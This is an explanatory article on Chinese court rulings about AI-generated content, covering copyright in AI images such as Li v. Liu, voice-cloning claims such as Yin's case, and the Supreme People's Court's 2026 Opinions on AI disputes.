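# Chinese court rulings on AI-generated content and their role as AI law

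## How Chinese courts decide AI cases without an AI statute

China has no dedicated AI statute, so judges decide lawsuits over AI-generated pictures, cloned voices and chatbots' false statements under general laws, chiefly the Civil Code and the Copyright Law. The current texts of both laws date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Three rulings became models for these disputes. In Li v. Liu (2023), the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture the plaintiff had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. In Yin's case (2024), the same court protected a voice artist whose voice had been copied with AI. In the Ultraman case (2024), the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an AI image service liable for pictures of the Japanese superhero.

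In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, followed with national guidance, the 24-article "Opinions on Lawfully Trying Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence Disputes" (the 2026 Opinions). In its launch notice, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (最高人民法院, 2026), the court said that China had not yet enacted an AI law and that the drafters had therefore tried to make full use of existing laws.

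### Where legislation stands

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, that it would work toward an AI law, according to Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum* (2023). The latest official plans suggest that the law is still some way off.

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC), the body that passes most national laws, both released their annual legislative plans on 11 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). Neither plan commits anyone to an AI bill in 2026. The State Council's preface promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", in the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), but no AI law is among the plan's 14 draft laws for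 submission to the NPCSC or on its long reserve list of drafts in preparation. The NPCSC's own plan, 全国人大常委会 (2026), lists 15 bills already under review, 19 bills due for a first reading, and a bottom tier of preparatory projects that includes AI. The bodies concerned are to research and draft these projects, and the NPCSC will schedule a review "as circumstances allow".

Officials have repeated the promise since. In July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, spoke of speeding up the AI law, as 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported. Another agency official did so on 3 November, this time calling it a "basic, comprehensive" law. The next day, the business outlet Caixin (財新) pointed out in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that China still had no unified national AI statute. The NPCSC adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest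 litigation by prosecutors and Antarctic activities at the session that closed on 6 November. The only AI item in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) is the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Some of this slowness is deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described the strategy in an interview with Legal Daily (法治日报), *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). Lawmakers first write narrow rules for particular fields, then pass a unified law once conditions are ripe. Zhi counts court cases among the experience that law can draw on.

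Legislators are writing narrow rules on AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI, though the text Cowhig (2026) translated is mostly a statement of what the state supports. In August the NPCSC began reviewing a new chapter on autonomous vehicles for the Road Traffic Safety Law, according to Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026). Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI industry regulations in 2022, and at least half a dozen other provinces and cities had drafts before their local legislatures by October 2026. The state news weekly Liaowang (瞭望) surveyed those drafts in *AI立法地方探路* (2026) and found that scholars and local legislators agreed local rules cannot settle who is responsible when AI causes harm, or who holds intellectual property rights in training data and generated data. People bring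 both of these questions to court.

### What a judge applies instead

Most of the claims come from the Civil Code, which protects a person's name, likeness, reputation, privacy and voice, and contains the general law of torts. The Copyright Law determines what counts as a work and who can be its author. The Personal Information Protection Law governs how personal data is handled, including in model training. The SPC also drew on the laws on cybersecurity, data security, unfair competition, consumer protection and civil procedure when it wrote the 2026 Opinions.

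The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, are administrative rules issued by a group of ministries and agencies and enforced by regulators. They impose duties on companies that provide AI services to the public, covering matters such as training data, labelling, data protection and users' rights. They do not give an injured person a claim for damages.

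The Interim Measures can still matter a good deal in a private lawsuit. Under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, a claimant has to show that the defendant infringed a protected right, that damage followed, and that the defendant was at fault. The right comes from the Civil Code or the Copyright Law, but the Measures can help establish fault. The judge has to ask what precautions a careful provider would have taken, and the Measures list what providers are supposed to do. If they require a channel for complaints and the defendant had none, the judge has a concrete reason to find that the defendant was careless. The Guangzhou court reasoned along these lines in the Ultraman case. This inference is limited, because the broken rule may have nothing to do with the claimant's loss, and a provider that follows every rule may still have been careless.

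Under the SPC's 2009 rules on citation in judgments, a civil judgment must rest on statutes or the SPC's judicial interpretations, and it may also cite State Council regulations directly. A court can use ministry-level rules such as the Interim Measures to support its reasoning if it finds them lawful and valid, but it cannot base its decision on them.

Xu (2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正*, criticises proposals to set tort liability by an AI system's risk grade, an approach Xu traces to the European Union. Xu argues that risk grades belong to administrative law and that tort liability should still depend on which right the defendant infringed. A judge who uses the Interim Measures only as evidence of what care requires respects that distinction.

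### Why test cases reach the internet courts

All three rulings came from China's internet courts, which sit in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou and hear online disputes. According to JD Supra's *Chinese court says that Using AI to copy Is problematic*, these courts had jurisdiction over online copyright cases at the time and usually ruled within a few months, while ordinary courts took six months to two years. The Supreme People's Court's 2018 provisions also gave the internet courts jurisdiction over disputes about personal rights infringed online.

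AI-generated pictures and voices circulate mostly online, so early disputes about them went almost automatically to these three courts. Li v. Liu began when a blogger illustrated an article with another person's picture and cropped out the watermark. The dispute was small, but it quickly reached judges who handle almost only online cases.

The internet courts are courts of first instance that hear cases a district court would otherwise take, and the losing side can appeal. The best-known Chinese rulings on AI therefore come from near the bottom of the judicial hierarchy, and their influence depends on how higher courts treat them.

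### How one judgment gains wider weight

A judgment binds its parties, but China has no doctrine of binding precedent, so another judge may decide the next case differently, even in the same court.

The first level of recognition above an ordinary ruling is publication as a "typical case". Courts at every level publish collections of these cases, summarizing the facts and reasoning, to show other judges and the public how they handle a kind of dispute. On 10 September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court (北京互联网法院) released a collection on AI, *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), with Li v. Liu as the first case. Publication does not change the ruling's legal force. Under the SPC's 2020 guidance on searching for similar cases, a judge who finds such a case may use it as a reference or disregard it.

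A ruling carries more weight once it enters the People's Court Case Database, which the Supreme People's Court (SPC) opened in 2024. The database holds "reference cases" that the SPC has reviewed. Its working rules require judges to search it for similar cases and consult any they find. Judges may use the reasoning from a reference case in their own judgments, but they may not cite the case as the legal basis for a ruling.

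The SPC's judicial committee, its highest decision-making body, selects a small number of rulings as "guiding cases". Under the SPC's 2010 provisions on case guidance, courts "should refer to" a guiding case when they try a similar case. Guiding cases are the closest thing China has to precedent, but the 2015 implementing rules let a judge cite one only among the reasons for a decision, not as its legal basis.

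Finally, the SPC may adopt the rule from a judgment in one of its own documents, and the rule's legal effect then depends on the type of document. A judicial interpretation, which carries a "Fashi" number, has the force of law under the SPC's 2007 provisions on judicial interpretations. A court can base a judgment on one and must cite it when it does. Opinions usually carry a "Fafa" number. Documents with this number are guidance to lower courts on how the SPC interprets the statutes, and the statutes remain the legal basis.

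### The 2026 Opinions

The 2026 Opinions are numbered Fafa [2026] No. 10, so they belong to the weaker type. A member of the judicial committee called them a "normative document" during the committee's review, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) in People's Court Daily (人民法院报), the court system's newspaper. A judge who follows them still has to cite the Civil Code or another statute, and the drafters made that easier by tying several articles to a particular provision of the Code. The difference may be smaller in practice, because higher courts review the judgments of lower ones and few judges will want to explain on appeal why they departed from the SPC's published view.

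The court set up a drafting group in 2025. According to People's Court Daily, the group reviewed the rules in relevant database cases and the questions about AI that judges had most often sent to Fadawang, an online platform where judges put legal questions to higher courts. It also studied foreign legislation and case law and consulted local courts, companies, academics and government departments. The judicial committee then went through the draft line by line and made changes, asking for additions such as a clause on digital likenesses of the dead and a separate article on crime. Much of the document came from lower-court experience. Article 4, on synthetic voices and faces, clearly parallels Yin's case, while Articles 7 and 12 deal with the liability of AI services.

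Under Article 3, a person is liable for harm done with AI only if that person was at fault, unless a statute expressly provides otherwise. Other Chinese laws already contain such exceptions. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even without fault, and a company that mishandles personal data has to prove that it was not at fault. In all other cases, the judge weighs circumstances including the setting in which the defendant used the AI, how autonomous and transparent the system was, and how far the harm could spread. The judge assesses developers and providers by what they did to prevent harm and what was technically possible, and users by how well they could foresee and control the harm.

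The SPC's stated reason for defaulting to fault-based liability is industrial policy as much as legal principle. Heavy liability at an early stage could discourage innovation, as People's Daily (人民日报) explained in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu reaches the same default on doctrinal grounds, arguing that the label "high-risk" cannot by itself justify strict liability and that a fault test lets a court look closely at what each party did. This default burdens claimants, who may have to prove carelessness inside a system they cannot inspect. Article 17 partly addresses this by directing courts to guide the parties in producing evidence and to bring in technical investigators and other experts where needed. The judicial committee also wanted to make clear that companies could not take the profits and leave the responsibility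 to others.

The Opinions do not address whether AI output can have copyright or whether a developer may train a model on other people's works without permission. In effect, the SPC has left these questions, the hardest in copyright, to the trial courts for now. Li Jian, who heads the SPC's intellectual property division, said that views had diverged widely during drafting (刘, 2026, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*). The drafting group plans to guide lower courts through reference cases and answers on Fadawang, and to write a formal rule when there is enough experience to support one. Article 22 likewise calls for full use of the case database. Higher courts are also to take over cases that could establish a rule, according to a second People's Court Daily article (人民法院报, 2026, *以人为本智能向善*).

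### The case for and against court-made rules

One advantage of relying on courts is speed. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the statute is still being prepared. Since that announcement, the internet courts have decided all three founding cases, and the Supreme People's Court has drafted and issued national guidance.

Courts also work from actual facts. In Li v. Liu, the judges had the image generator run in front of them and saw that changing a prompt or a setting produced a different picture. Legislators have to guess at such things for every tool and every use at once. Zhi also favours narrow rules, arguing that AI applications vary so much between industries that a comprehensive law risks containing only empty principles. Courts' mistakes are also easier to undo. An appeal court can overturn a bad judgment, or later judges can decline to follow it, whereas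 a bad statute binds a whole industry until lawmakers amend it.

The same lack of binding force is a problem for anyone who needs to know the rules in advance. Zhao observes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts have sometimes reached different outcomes on who is liable for harm from AI. A company cannot safely design a product around a first-instance ruling, because the next court does not have to follow it.

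Court rulings also depend on who sues whom. In the Ultraman case, the rights holder asked the court to have Ultraman pictures removed from the training data. The court could not order this because the defendant had not trained the model, and the company that had was not a party to the lawsuit. A statute could have covered both companies.

The most serious limit on courts is that they can do little about harm that nobody has yet suffered. Article 8 of the Opinions lets them issue quick injunctions to protect personality rights, but even these require an identifiable victim and evidence of an infringement. Only lawmakers and regulators can require a developer to test a model before release or obtain a licence, and they already demand security assessments and the filing of algorithms. Xu adds that some AI risks are poorly suited to litigation because the damage is severe, the information is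 expensive to get, and those responsible may well avoid being sued. This is a sound argument for having regulators as well as courts, but not against letting courts decide who owns a picture or who owes compensation for a cloned voice.

*Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Chinese courts faced a surge of AI cases, and that lawyers and other experts were openly warning that the lack of a unified legislative framework was hindering the courts. Its leading example was an employment case in which a Hangzhou court ruled against a financial technology firm that had dismissed a worker after telling him that AI could replace him. The court presented its judgment as an "exemplary case" for future rulings, but other courts can decide whether to follow it. The 2026 Opinions, issued three months later, address part of the complaint by giving judges across the country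 the same default test of fault and the same reading of the law on synthetic voices. However, the Opinions cannot create new rights or regulatory duties, and judges deciding copyright in AI output must still work from Li v. Liu and the judgments that followed it.

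## Claiming copyright in an AI-generated image

Anyone who sues for copyright infringement over an AI-generated picture must first show that the picture is a "work", because copyright protects only works. Photographers and painters seldom have to argue this point. Lawyers call this requirement copyrightability, and a claimant who fails to meet it loses the copyright claim, however blatant the copying.

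### Two rulings about machine-written text

The first disputes concerned text. In April 2019 the Beijing Internet Court ruled in Feilin v. Baidu. Feilin, a law firm, had published an article with statistics and charts from a legal database, and it appeared on a Baidu platform without permission. According to Akin Gump's *Court Recognizes Copyright in AI-Generated Work* (2023), the court held that the automatically generated report was not a work because works must come from a natural person. The firm still won on the passages its lawyers had written. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, therefore lists the Beijing court among those that had protected AI-assisted text by 2020.

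A court in Shenzhen's Nanshan district went further at the end of 2019. Dreamwriter, a writing program owned by the internet company Tencent, had produced a stock market report, and another company had copied it onto its own website. The judges ruled that copyright protected the report as Tencent's work. They found the human creativity in the choices Tencent's staff had made beforehand about the data, the templates and the conditions that would trigger an article.

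Neither case involved a member of the public typing a request into a model that somebody else had built. Li v. Liu did.

### How Li made the picture

In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court recorded in detail how Li made an image with Stable Diffusion, free software that turns random noise step by step into a picture matching a written description. Li wanted a photograph-style close-up of a young woman at dusk. The judges worked from a video in which he re-enacted the process.

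Li first picked a general model for realistic Asian faces and a LoRA model, a small add-on file that teaches an image model a particular character or style, in this case girls in traditional Chinese dress. His prompt then described the type of picture ("ultra photorealistic", "color photo"), the subject (a "Japan idol" with reddish-brown plaits), the light ("golden hour") and the grain of the film. A much longer negative prompt listed what the model should avoid, such as missing fingers, blur and watermarks. Li had written only the negative terms that ruled out paintings, cartoons and 3D renderings. He had copied the rest from an online forum.

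He also set the parameters: 33 steps, a height of 768 pixels, a guidance scale of 9 (which controls how closely the model follows the prompt) and a seed of 2692150200 (which fixes the starting noise). The software will normally produce the same picture from the same seed, model, prompts and settings, so Li could repeat the process months later.

Li was not satisfied with the first picture. He set the weight of the LoRA model to 0.75, which produced a second picture, then lowered the seed by one, which produced a third. Finally, he produced a fourth by adding nine terms to the prompt, including "shy", "cool pose" and "viewing at camera". He posted the fourth picture on the social media platform Xiaohongshu on 26 February 2023, under the title "Spring Breeze Brings Tenderness", and tagged it as an AI illustration.

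Four days later Liu, a blogger with about 46,000 followers, used the image to illustrate a poem. Pictures downloaded from Xiaohongshu carry a watermark with the platform's name and the poster's user number, but Liu's copy had neither. Liu had found the picture through a web search and could not explain where it came from or what had happened to the watermark. The court inferred that Liu had removed it.

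### The four elements of a work

Article 3 of the Copyright Law defines works as original intellectual achievements in literature, art and science that can be expressed in a certain form. The court divided this definition into four elements and quickly found that the picture met two of them. It looked like any other photograph or painting, so it clearly belonged to the field of art and had a form of expression.

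To count as an intellectual achievement, the picture had to reflect a natural person's mental effort. The judges considered the whole process from Li's first idea to his final selection, and counted his design of the figure, his choice and ordering of prompts, his parameters and his selection of the picture that met his expectations. They also noted that the model had not retrieved an existing picture, as a search engine would, or rearranged elements that its designers had prepared.

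For a picture to be original, its author must have made it independently, and it must show the author's personal expression. This excludes what the court called "mechanical intellectual achievements", where anyone who follows the same formula gets the same result. The judges declined to rule that AI pictures always or never meet this standard. As a guideline, they said that the more a person's request differs from other people's, and the more specifically it describes the elements and composition, the more the picture shows that person's own expression. Li's picture met the standard because his prompts and parameters had shaped the figure and the layout, and his revisions reflected his own taste and judgment.

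One step in this reasoning is weak. The judges concluded from the changes Li demonstrated in court that different people would get different pictures. This rules out a mechanical formula but does not show that the differences come from the person. Lowering the seed by one also produces a new picture, which nobody can foresee, and Li could then only keep or reject it. The court found for Li "unless there is contrary evidence", and Liu had said only that Li's rights were uncertain.

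### Why Li was the author, and what he won

Article 11 of the Copyright Law requires an author to be a natural person, a legal person or an unincorporated organisation. The model therefore could not be the author, even though the court accepted that the model had "drawn" the picture.

The developer was a more plausible candidate, and the company behind the software had won in the Dreamwriter case. The Beijing judges reasoned that Stable Diffusion's developer had put its intellectual effort into making a tool, and had neither intended to create this picture nor taken part in generating it. Its licence also disclaimed any rights in the output. That left Li, who had configured the model and selected the result. The court added that he had to tell the public clearly that he had used AI, and found his "AI illustration" tag sufficient.

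Li had asked for an apology and 5,000 yuan. The court awarded him 500 yuan and ordered Liu to apologise online and keep the apology up for at least 24 hours. According to the court's English version, *A Civil Judgment (2023) Jing 0491 Min Chu No. 11279* (2023), neither side could establish Li's losses, Liu's gains or a normal licence fee. Liu had submitted screenshots of an offer of more than 12,000 AI pictures for 9.9 yuan to show how little such pictures are worth, but the judges could not tell whether those pictures were comparable. They therefore awarded the minimum in statutory damages, which range from 500 yuan to 5 million yuan. The Beijing Internet Court's 2025 case collection records that neither side appealed, so no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

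### Does a prompt supply only ideas?

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. A person who asks a painter for a girl with plaits at sunset has supplied an idea, and the painter owns the copyright in the painting. Critics of Li v. Liu say that a prompt is the same kind of request and that the model takes the painter's role. The court came close to accepting this description of the facts when it acknowledged that the model had basically produced the lines and colours.

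The judges distinguished the AI model from a commissioned painter, who has a will of their own and makes artistic choices while carrying out the commission. They reasoned that current models have no free will or legal personality, so the only possible author is the person using the model as a tool. They compared the model to a camera. Cameras, and later smartphones, reduced the effort of making a picture, but the law still protects photographs that show the photographer's original input. The judges also thought that extending this protection to AI-generated images would serve copyright's purpose of encouraging creation, because more people would create with the newest tools.

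The argument about will shows that the model is not an author, but it does not show that anyone else is, because a picture may have no author. *机器中的作者与创作* (2024), a Chinese article that compares generative AI with photography, accepts that possibility. It defines the author as the person who conceives a work in detail and controls its execution, and it proposes that judges set aside the machine's contribution before they assess the human one.

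Zhang Jinping (2025) criticises the camera comparison on more technical grounds in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, arguing that a camera mechanically fixes what the photographer has already pictured, whereas a generative model converts a description into an image "autonomously". Zhang warns that judges who look for originality in the conception may end up comparing conceptions when they decide whether one picture copies another, and holding the person who conceived a picture liable instead of the one who executed it. Zhang would still allow copyright in some AI output, but only if the claimant visualised the picture, kept enough control for that conception to be the effective cause of the result, and has a record of the process.

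Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, challenge the argument that copyright protection encourages creation. In their view, copyright law need only let the AI industry operate normally, and extra rewards for AI output would discourage people who create by traditional means. They add that an elaborate prompt does not by itself establish originality, because the model's intervention weakens the causal link between the user's actions and the output.

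These criticisms apply most strongly to someone who types one prompt and takes the first result. They are weaker when someone looks at each version and changes what they think is wrong, because that person is responding to the actual lines and colours. Li falls somewhere in between, having produced four versions but borrowed most of the negative prompt.

### What later claimants could prove

Later courts kept the basic principle of Li v. Liu but examined the evidence more closely. In October 2024 the Changshu People's Court, in Jiangsu province, protected a picture of a red half-heart balloon floating on a river, with its reflection completing the heart. The claimant, Lin, generated the picture with the image generator Midjourney and then edited it in Photoshop, according to China IP Law Update's *Chinese Court Again Rules AI-Generated Images Are Eligible for Copyright Protection*. Lin could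 therefore point to manual edits as well as prompts.

Lin's victory was narrow. The defendant, an inflatables company, had published a promotional picture very similar to Lin's and put a real half-heart balloon on a lake in Changshu. LexBlog reports that only the picture infringed Lin's copyright, because copyright covered Lin's rendering and not the idea behind it. So a claimant who proves authorship of an AI picture may still be unable to stop others from using its idea, even if that is the most valuable part.

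On 19 March 2025, another Jiangsu court, in Zhangjiagang, became the first to refuse copyright in an AI-generated picture. Feng had used Midjourney to make three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs that looked as if they were made of jelly. She posted them on Xiaohongshu with her prompt, hoping to interest manufacturers. One company approached her about a licence, but the talks failed. The defendants then made similar designs in Midjourney with the help of her prompt, modified them over several rounds, and manufactured and sold the chairs. Feng sued for 200,000 yuan and lost, and the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed her appeal, according to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

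Feng had no record of refining her pictures. When she entered almost the same prompt again, Midjourney returned noticeably different chairs, and she acknowledged that its output was random. The court took this as a sign that her words had not determined the designs. It required clear records of the creative process, showing choices and modifications that altered the model's first output.

Technology's Legal Edge argues that the Beijing, Changshu and Zhangjiagang courts all applied the same principle to different facts, which seems right. Li and Lin had revised their pictures, while Feng claimed copyright in the first results the model gave. Feng's failure to regenerate the images is weaker evidence. A watercolourist could not paint the same picture twice either, and Li could repeat his mainly because he had the seed. The failure does support the narrower point that one short prompt leaves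 most of the design to the model.

The next case also depended on records of how the image was generated. Zhou, a content creator, sued a Beijing technology company over a picture called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant". The company replied that both sides had worked on the prompts. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou had no generation records and instead offered a simulation made during the lawsuit. The Beijing Internet Court rejected the simulation and ruled against Zhou, who also lost on appeal.

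Li's video was also a later re-enactment, so timing cannot explain the different outcomes. Li recreated the disputed picture from his models, prompts and seed, whereas Zhou had the software describe the finished picture in words, which does not show what Zhou originally typed. The court also put the burden of proof more firmly on the claimant than it had in 2023. Judge Wang Yanjie explained that making a picture with AI takes much less mental effort than drawing one, so judges need to look closely at whether the person contributed anything original. Wang advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches, successive versions and notes of what they selected and changed.

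The same court has accepted that people cannot always produce such records. In a contract dispute in its 2025 collection, a platform had hidden a user's roughly 200-character answer because its detection tool classified the text as AI-generated. The judges said the user should normally have provided drafts or source files as initial evidence of human authorship, but that it was unreasonable to expect drafts of a short text written on the spot. The platform lost because it could not explain its tool's result. The user was not claiming copyright, however, and someone who wants exclusive rights in a picture can reasonably expect to need more proof.

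Claimants have also tried to protect their prompts. In 2022, a company in Chengdu wrote six sets of English prompts for Midjourney, for pictures of jellyfish, mushrooms and koi in the style of the Art Nouveau painter Alphonse Mucha. It later sued over pictures on another company's Xiaohongshu account. The Huangpu District People's Court in Shanghai held that the prompts were not works, China IP Law Update reported in *Shanghai Huangpu District People's Court* (2026). *Copyright in AI prompts* (2026) dates the judgment to 6 November 2025. The Zhangjiagang court had already refused protection for Feng's prompts, as China Law Insight noted. These rulings are consistent with Li v. Liu, where the court treated the picture as the work and the prompts as evidence of how Li shaped it. But they make it harder to win with prompts alone, since a claimant has to show how unprotected words led to protected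 expression.

### The Supreme People's Court leaves the question open

In April 2026 the SPC gave lower courts some direction in its five-year plan for intellectual property cases, *人民法院知识产权司法保护实施方案（2026—2030 年）* (2026). Judges are to consider what a person typed and how that person selected and modified the output, then decide whether the result reflects a natural person's original choices and expression. This is close to the approach in Li v. Liu, and it implies that some AI output can qualify for copyright. But the plan is a work programme, and it lists rules on who owns AI output as still to be studied.

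Five months later the SPC left copyrightability out of the 2026 Opinions. In a commentary covered by the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026), the drafters wrote that a work must be created by a human, be original, and have a certain form of expression. Feilin's claim to the generated report had failed on the first requirement. The drafters also wrote that users' claims to copyright in AI output were no longer rare, and that scholars and practitioners were far from agreeing on whether such output could meet the three requirements.

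They also gave a weaker reason, that no country had yet made a rule on whether AI output can be copyrighted. Zhang Jinping points out that Britain created a category of "computer-generated works" in 1988, although programs then only followed rules that people had written.

The SPC was more willing to decide the parallel question for patents. Under the Opinions, a person who uses AI to make an invention counts as its inventor if they made a creative contribution to its substantive features. Copyright is harder because judges have to find the human contribution in the expression itself, and the model produces most of the expression in a generated picture.

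Other state bodies have promised rules. The national five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for exploring how to assign rights in AI output, according to the SPC's launch notice for the Opinions. On 7 September 2026, the day the Opinions appeared, the National Copyright Administration published its own plan for the same period, which makes rules on generative AI and training data a priority, according to MLex's *China's latest copyright strategy calls for rules on training data, generative AI* (2026). The agency plans a fair-use system for training data that is meant to balance innovation against creators' rights, according to EHangzhou's *China unveils copyright plan for 2026-30* (2026). On AI output, it has reportedly made a more general commitment to update copyright rules as the technology advances.

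The agency also wants people to register 9.5 million works a year by 2030, up from 7.49 million in 2025. Registration is voluntary in China, and a court can question whether the claim on a certificate is valid. In a passage on bulk and abusive lawsuits in its April plan, the SPC tells judges to examine more strictly whether claimed rights are legitimate. The owner of a registered AI image may therefore still have to prove how they made it.

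## Suing over a cloned voice

A person's voice is not a work, so the Copyright Law gives little help to a voice actor whose voice has been cloned, especially if a studio owns the copyright in her recordings. She has a better claim under the Civil Code's rules on personality rights, which also protect the voice. On 23 April 2024, in Yin's case, the Beijing Internet Court became the first Chinese court to uphold such a claim over an AI-generated voice. The SPC later adopted much the same approach in the 2026 Opinions.

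### How Yin's voice reached an app

Yin, a voice-over artist, heard from a friend that narration in her voice was circulating on several well-known apps, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s Beijing Internet Court Recognizes Personality Rights in Generative AI Case*. Cao (2024) reported in *AI-generated voice mimicry infringes on rights* that some of it was in audiobooks. Yin traced the voice to a text-to-speech product, which reads typed text aloud.

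A media company had commissioned Yin to make a sound recording and owned the copyright in it. It gave the audio to a software company and let that company use, copy and modify it for commercial purposes. The software company built the text-to-speech product from this single recording and sold it on a Shanghai company's cloud platform. A reseller in Beijing then ordered the product for another Beijing company, whose app offered the voice to the public without altering it.

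Yin sued all five companies. The media company replied that it owned the recordings and that everyone had signed contracts and paid fees. The software company said it had the media company's permission, and the app company said it had bought the product through proper channels. The cloud platform and the reseller said they had only hosted the product or passed it on.

### A voice as a kind of likeness

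Article 1023 of the Civil Code extends the rules on likeness to voices, with the necessary changes, rather than setting detailed rules for voices. Article 1018 defines a likeness as an external image by which people can identify a particular person, and Article 1019 forbids anyone to make, use or publish it without that person's consent. A claimant therefore has to show that the voice identifies her and that the defendant used it without her consent.

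Chinese scholars disagree about whether this makes the voice a separate right. Yin won without a separate statutory right, but Jiahan He supports creating one in *Protection of Voice Actors' Rights and Interests in the Context of AI*, partly because a voice, unlike a likeness, doesn't need a medium such as a photograph.

The court held that a synthetic voice is identifiable if the general public, or the public in a relevant field, can link it to a particular person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. Including the public in a relevant field helps someone like Yin, whose clients and regular listeners may know her voice when most people do not. The judges compared the synthetic voice with Yin's in court and found the two highly consistent on all three features. They also relied on the fact that the software company had used only her voice.

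The app company had argued that watermarks in synthetic audio broke the link between the audio and any real person. This argument could not help the company under this test, because a watermark meant for software does not change whom a listener recognises.

### What the media company could not license

The media company owned the copyright in the recording, so it could decide who copied and distributed it. The court held that this copyright did not include the right to let others clone the voice. Yin had not given informed consent to any AI use, so the media company had no such permission to pass on, and the software company could not rely on its contract as a defence.

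Article 1019 has a similar rule that a photographer who owns the copyright in a portrait still needs the sitter's consent to publish it. The case for requiring consent is arguably stronger with a voice clone, because a portrait shows one moment that the sitter posed for, while the software company's product could make Yin appear to say anything.

### Who paid and who apologised

The court ordered the software company to pay damages and apologise, the media company to pay damages, and the app company to apologise. The cloud platform and the reseller had to do neither.

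The court ordered only the companies it found at fault to pay damages. The media and software companies had used Yin's voice without her permission. The app company did not know that permission was missing and had paid a reasonable price, so it could reasonably assume that the product was properly licensed, according to a case summary from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The court also found that the cloud platform and the reseller were not at fault.

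The apology did not depend on fault in the same way. Article 995 of the Code lets a victim demand an apology from whoever infringed a personality right, and Article 1000 requires the apology to be proportionate to the act and its effects. The app company had used Yin's voice without her consent, even if innocently.

That does not explain why the cloud platform and the reseller did not have to apologise. The SPC's summary, translated in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025), treats all five companies as infringers. The likely reason is that Yin had asked only the software company and the app company to apologise. That would also explain why the media company, which was at fault, had to pay but not apologise.

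Yin had claimed 600,000 yuan. The court estimated her loss at 250,000 yuan after considering the circumstances of the infringement, the market value of similar products and how often people had played the audio. Because the estimate was not based on documented losses, it gives later claimants only a rough guide. The amount was 500 times what Li received for his picture. The companies had already withdrawn the products, so the judges did not need to order them to stop.

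Nobody appealed the ruling, and the SPC has since listed it twice as a typical case. The first listing, on 26 May 2025, was in a set marking five years since the Civil Code's adoption. The second, in June 2025, was in a set on personality rights and information technology, according to the law firm Marks & Clerk.

### How many people must recognise the voice?

The Beijing Internet Court later applied the test to a better-known claimant, as MLex's *Chinese court expands voice rights to cover AI clones in e-commerce dispute* (2025) reported. An online shop promoted books on family education with videos that combined real footage of a parenting expert, also surnamed Li, with an AI imitation of Li's voice. The judges reasoned that Li's reputation in this field and the subject of the books made viewers more likely to connect the voice with Li.

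An outside promoter had published the videos, but the Beijing Internet Court held the shop jointly liable. The court said the shop could review the videos and should have checked whether Li had agreed to them. Under the 2026 Opinions, buyers can also claim punitive damages if a fake celebrity endorsement amounts to fraud.

A court in Chengdu had taken a stricter view in December 2024. A professional voice actor sued over "Meng Shuai", a synthetic voice in an app, and submitted four voiceprint reports that put its similarity to his voice at between 88% and 95%. The defendant submitted two reports that put the similarity at about 65% and 63%. It also said it had built the voice from open-source or licensed data and had not cloned anyone's voice.

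The judges listened to the samples and heard a resemblance, but they thought the general public would not connect the synthetic voice with the actor. They gave no weight to the voiceprint reports and dismissed the claim. They added that, without proof of infringement, the actor had to tolerate similarity "within reasonable limits".

It makes sense to tolerate some similarity, because many people sound alike and an actor who could forbid every similar voice would in effect control the voices of strangers. But this reasoning applies only if the developer did not copy the actor, and Marks & Clerk point out that the court never made the defendant disclose its training data. They also argue convincingly that only celebrities can win if the general public has to recognise a voice, and Yin might well have lost under that standard.

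Jiahan He proposes that courts rely less on judges' own listening and more on experts and voiceprint thresholds, and suggests 80% similarity as one possible cut-off. Under that cut-off, the actor in the Chengdu case would have won if the court used his reports and lost if it used the app's. A similarity score also cannot show whether a listener would think of the actor.

In a dispute over a picture, the Beijing court accepted that recognition by a very small audience was enough. A member of a WeChat photography group used AI to turn another member's profile photo into a revealing anime-style image, then posted it in the group. The judges found that group members could recognise the woman from her face shape, her pose and the conversation around the picture. If the same reasoning applies to voices, recognition by an actor's regular clients could be enough.

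### Article 4 compared with the ruling

Under Article 4 of the 2026 Opinions, courts are to uphold a voice claim when four conditions are met: the person did not consent, someone used their voice as training material, the system imitated their timbre, intonation and pronunciation style, and the resulting voice identifies them.

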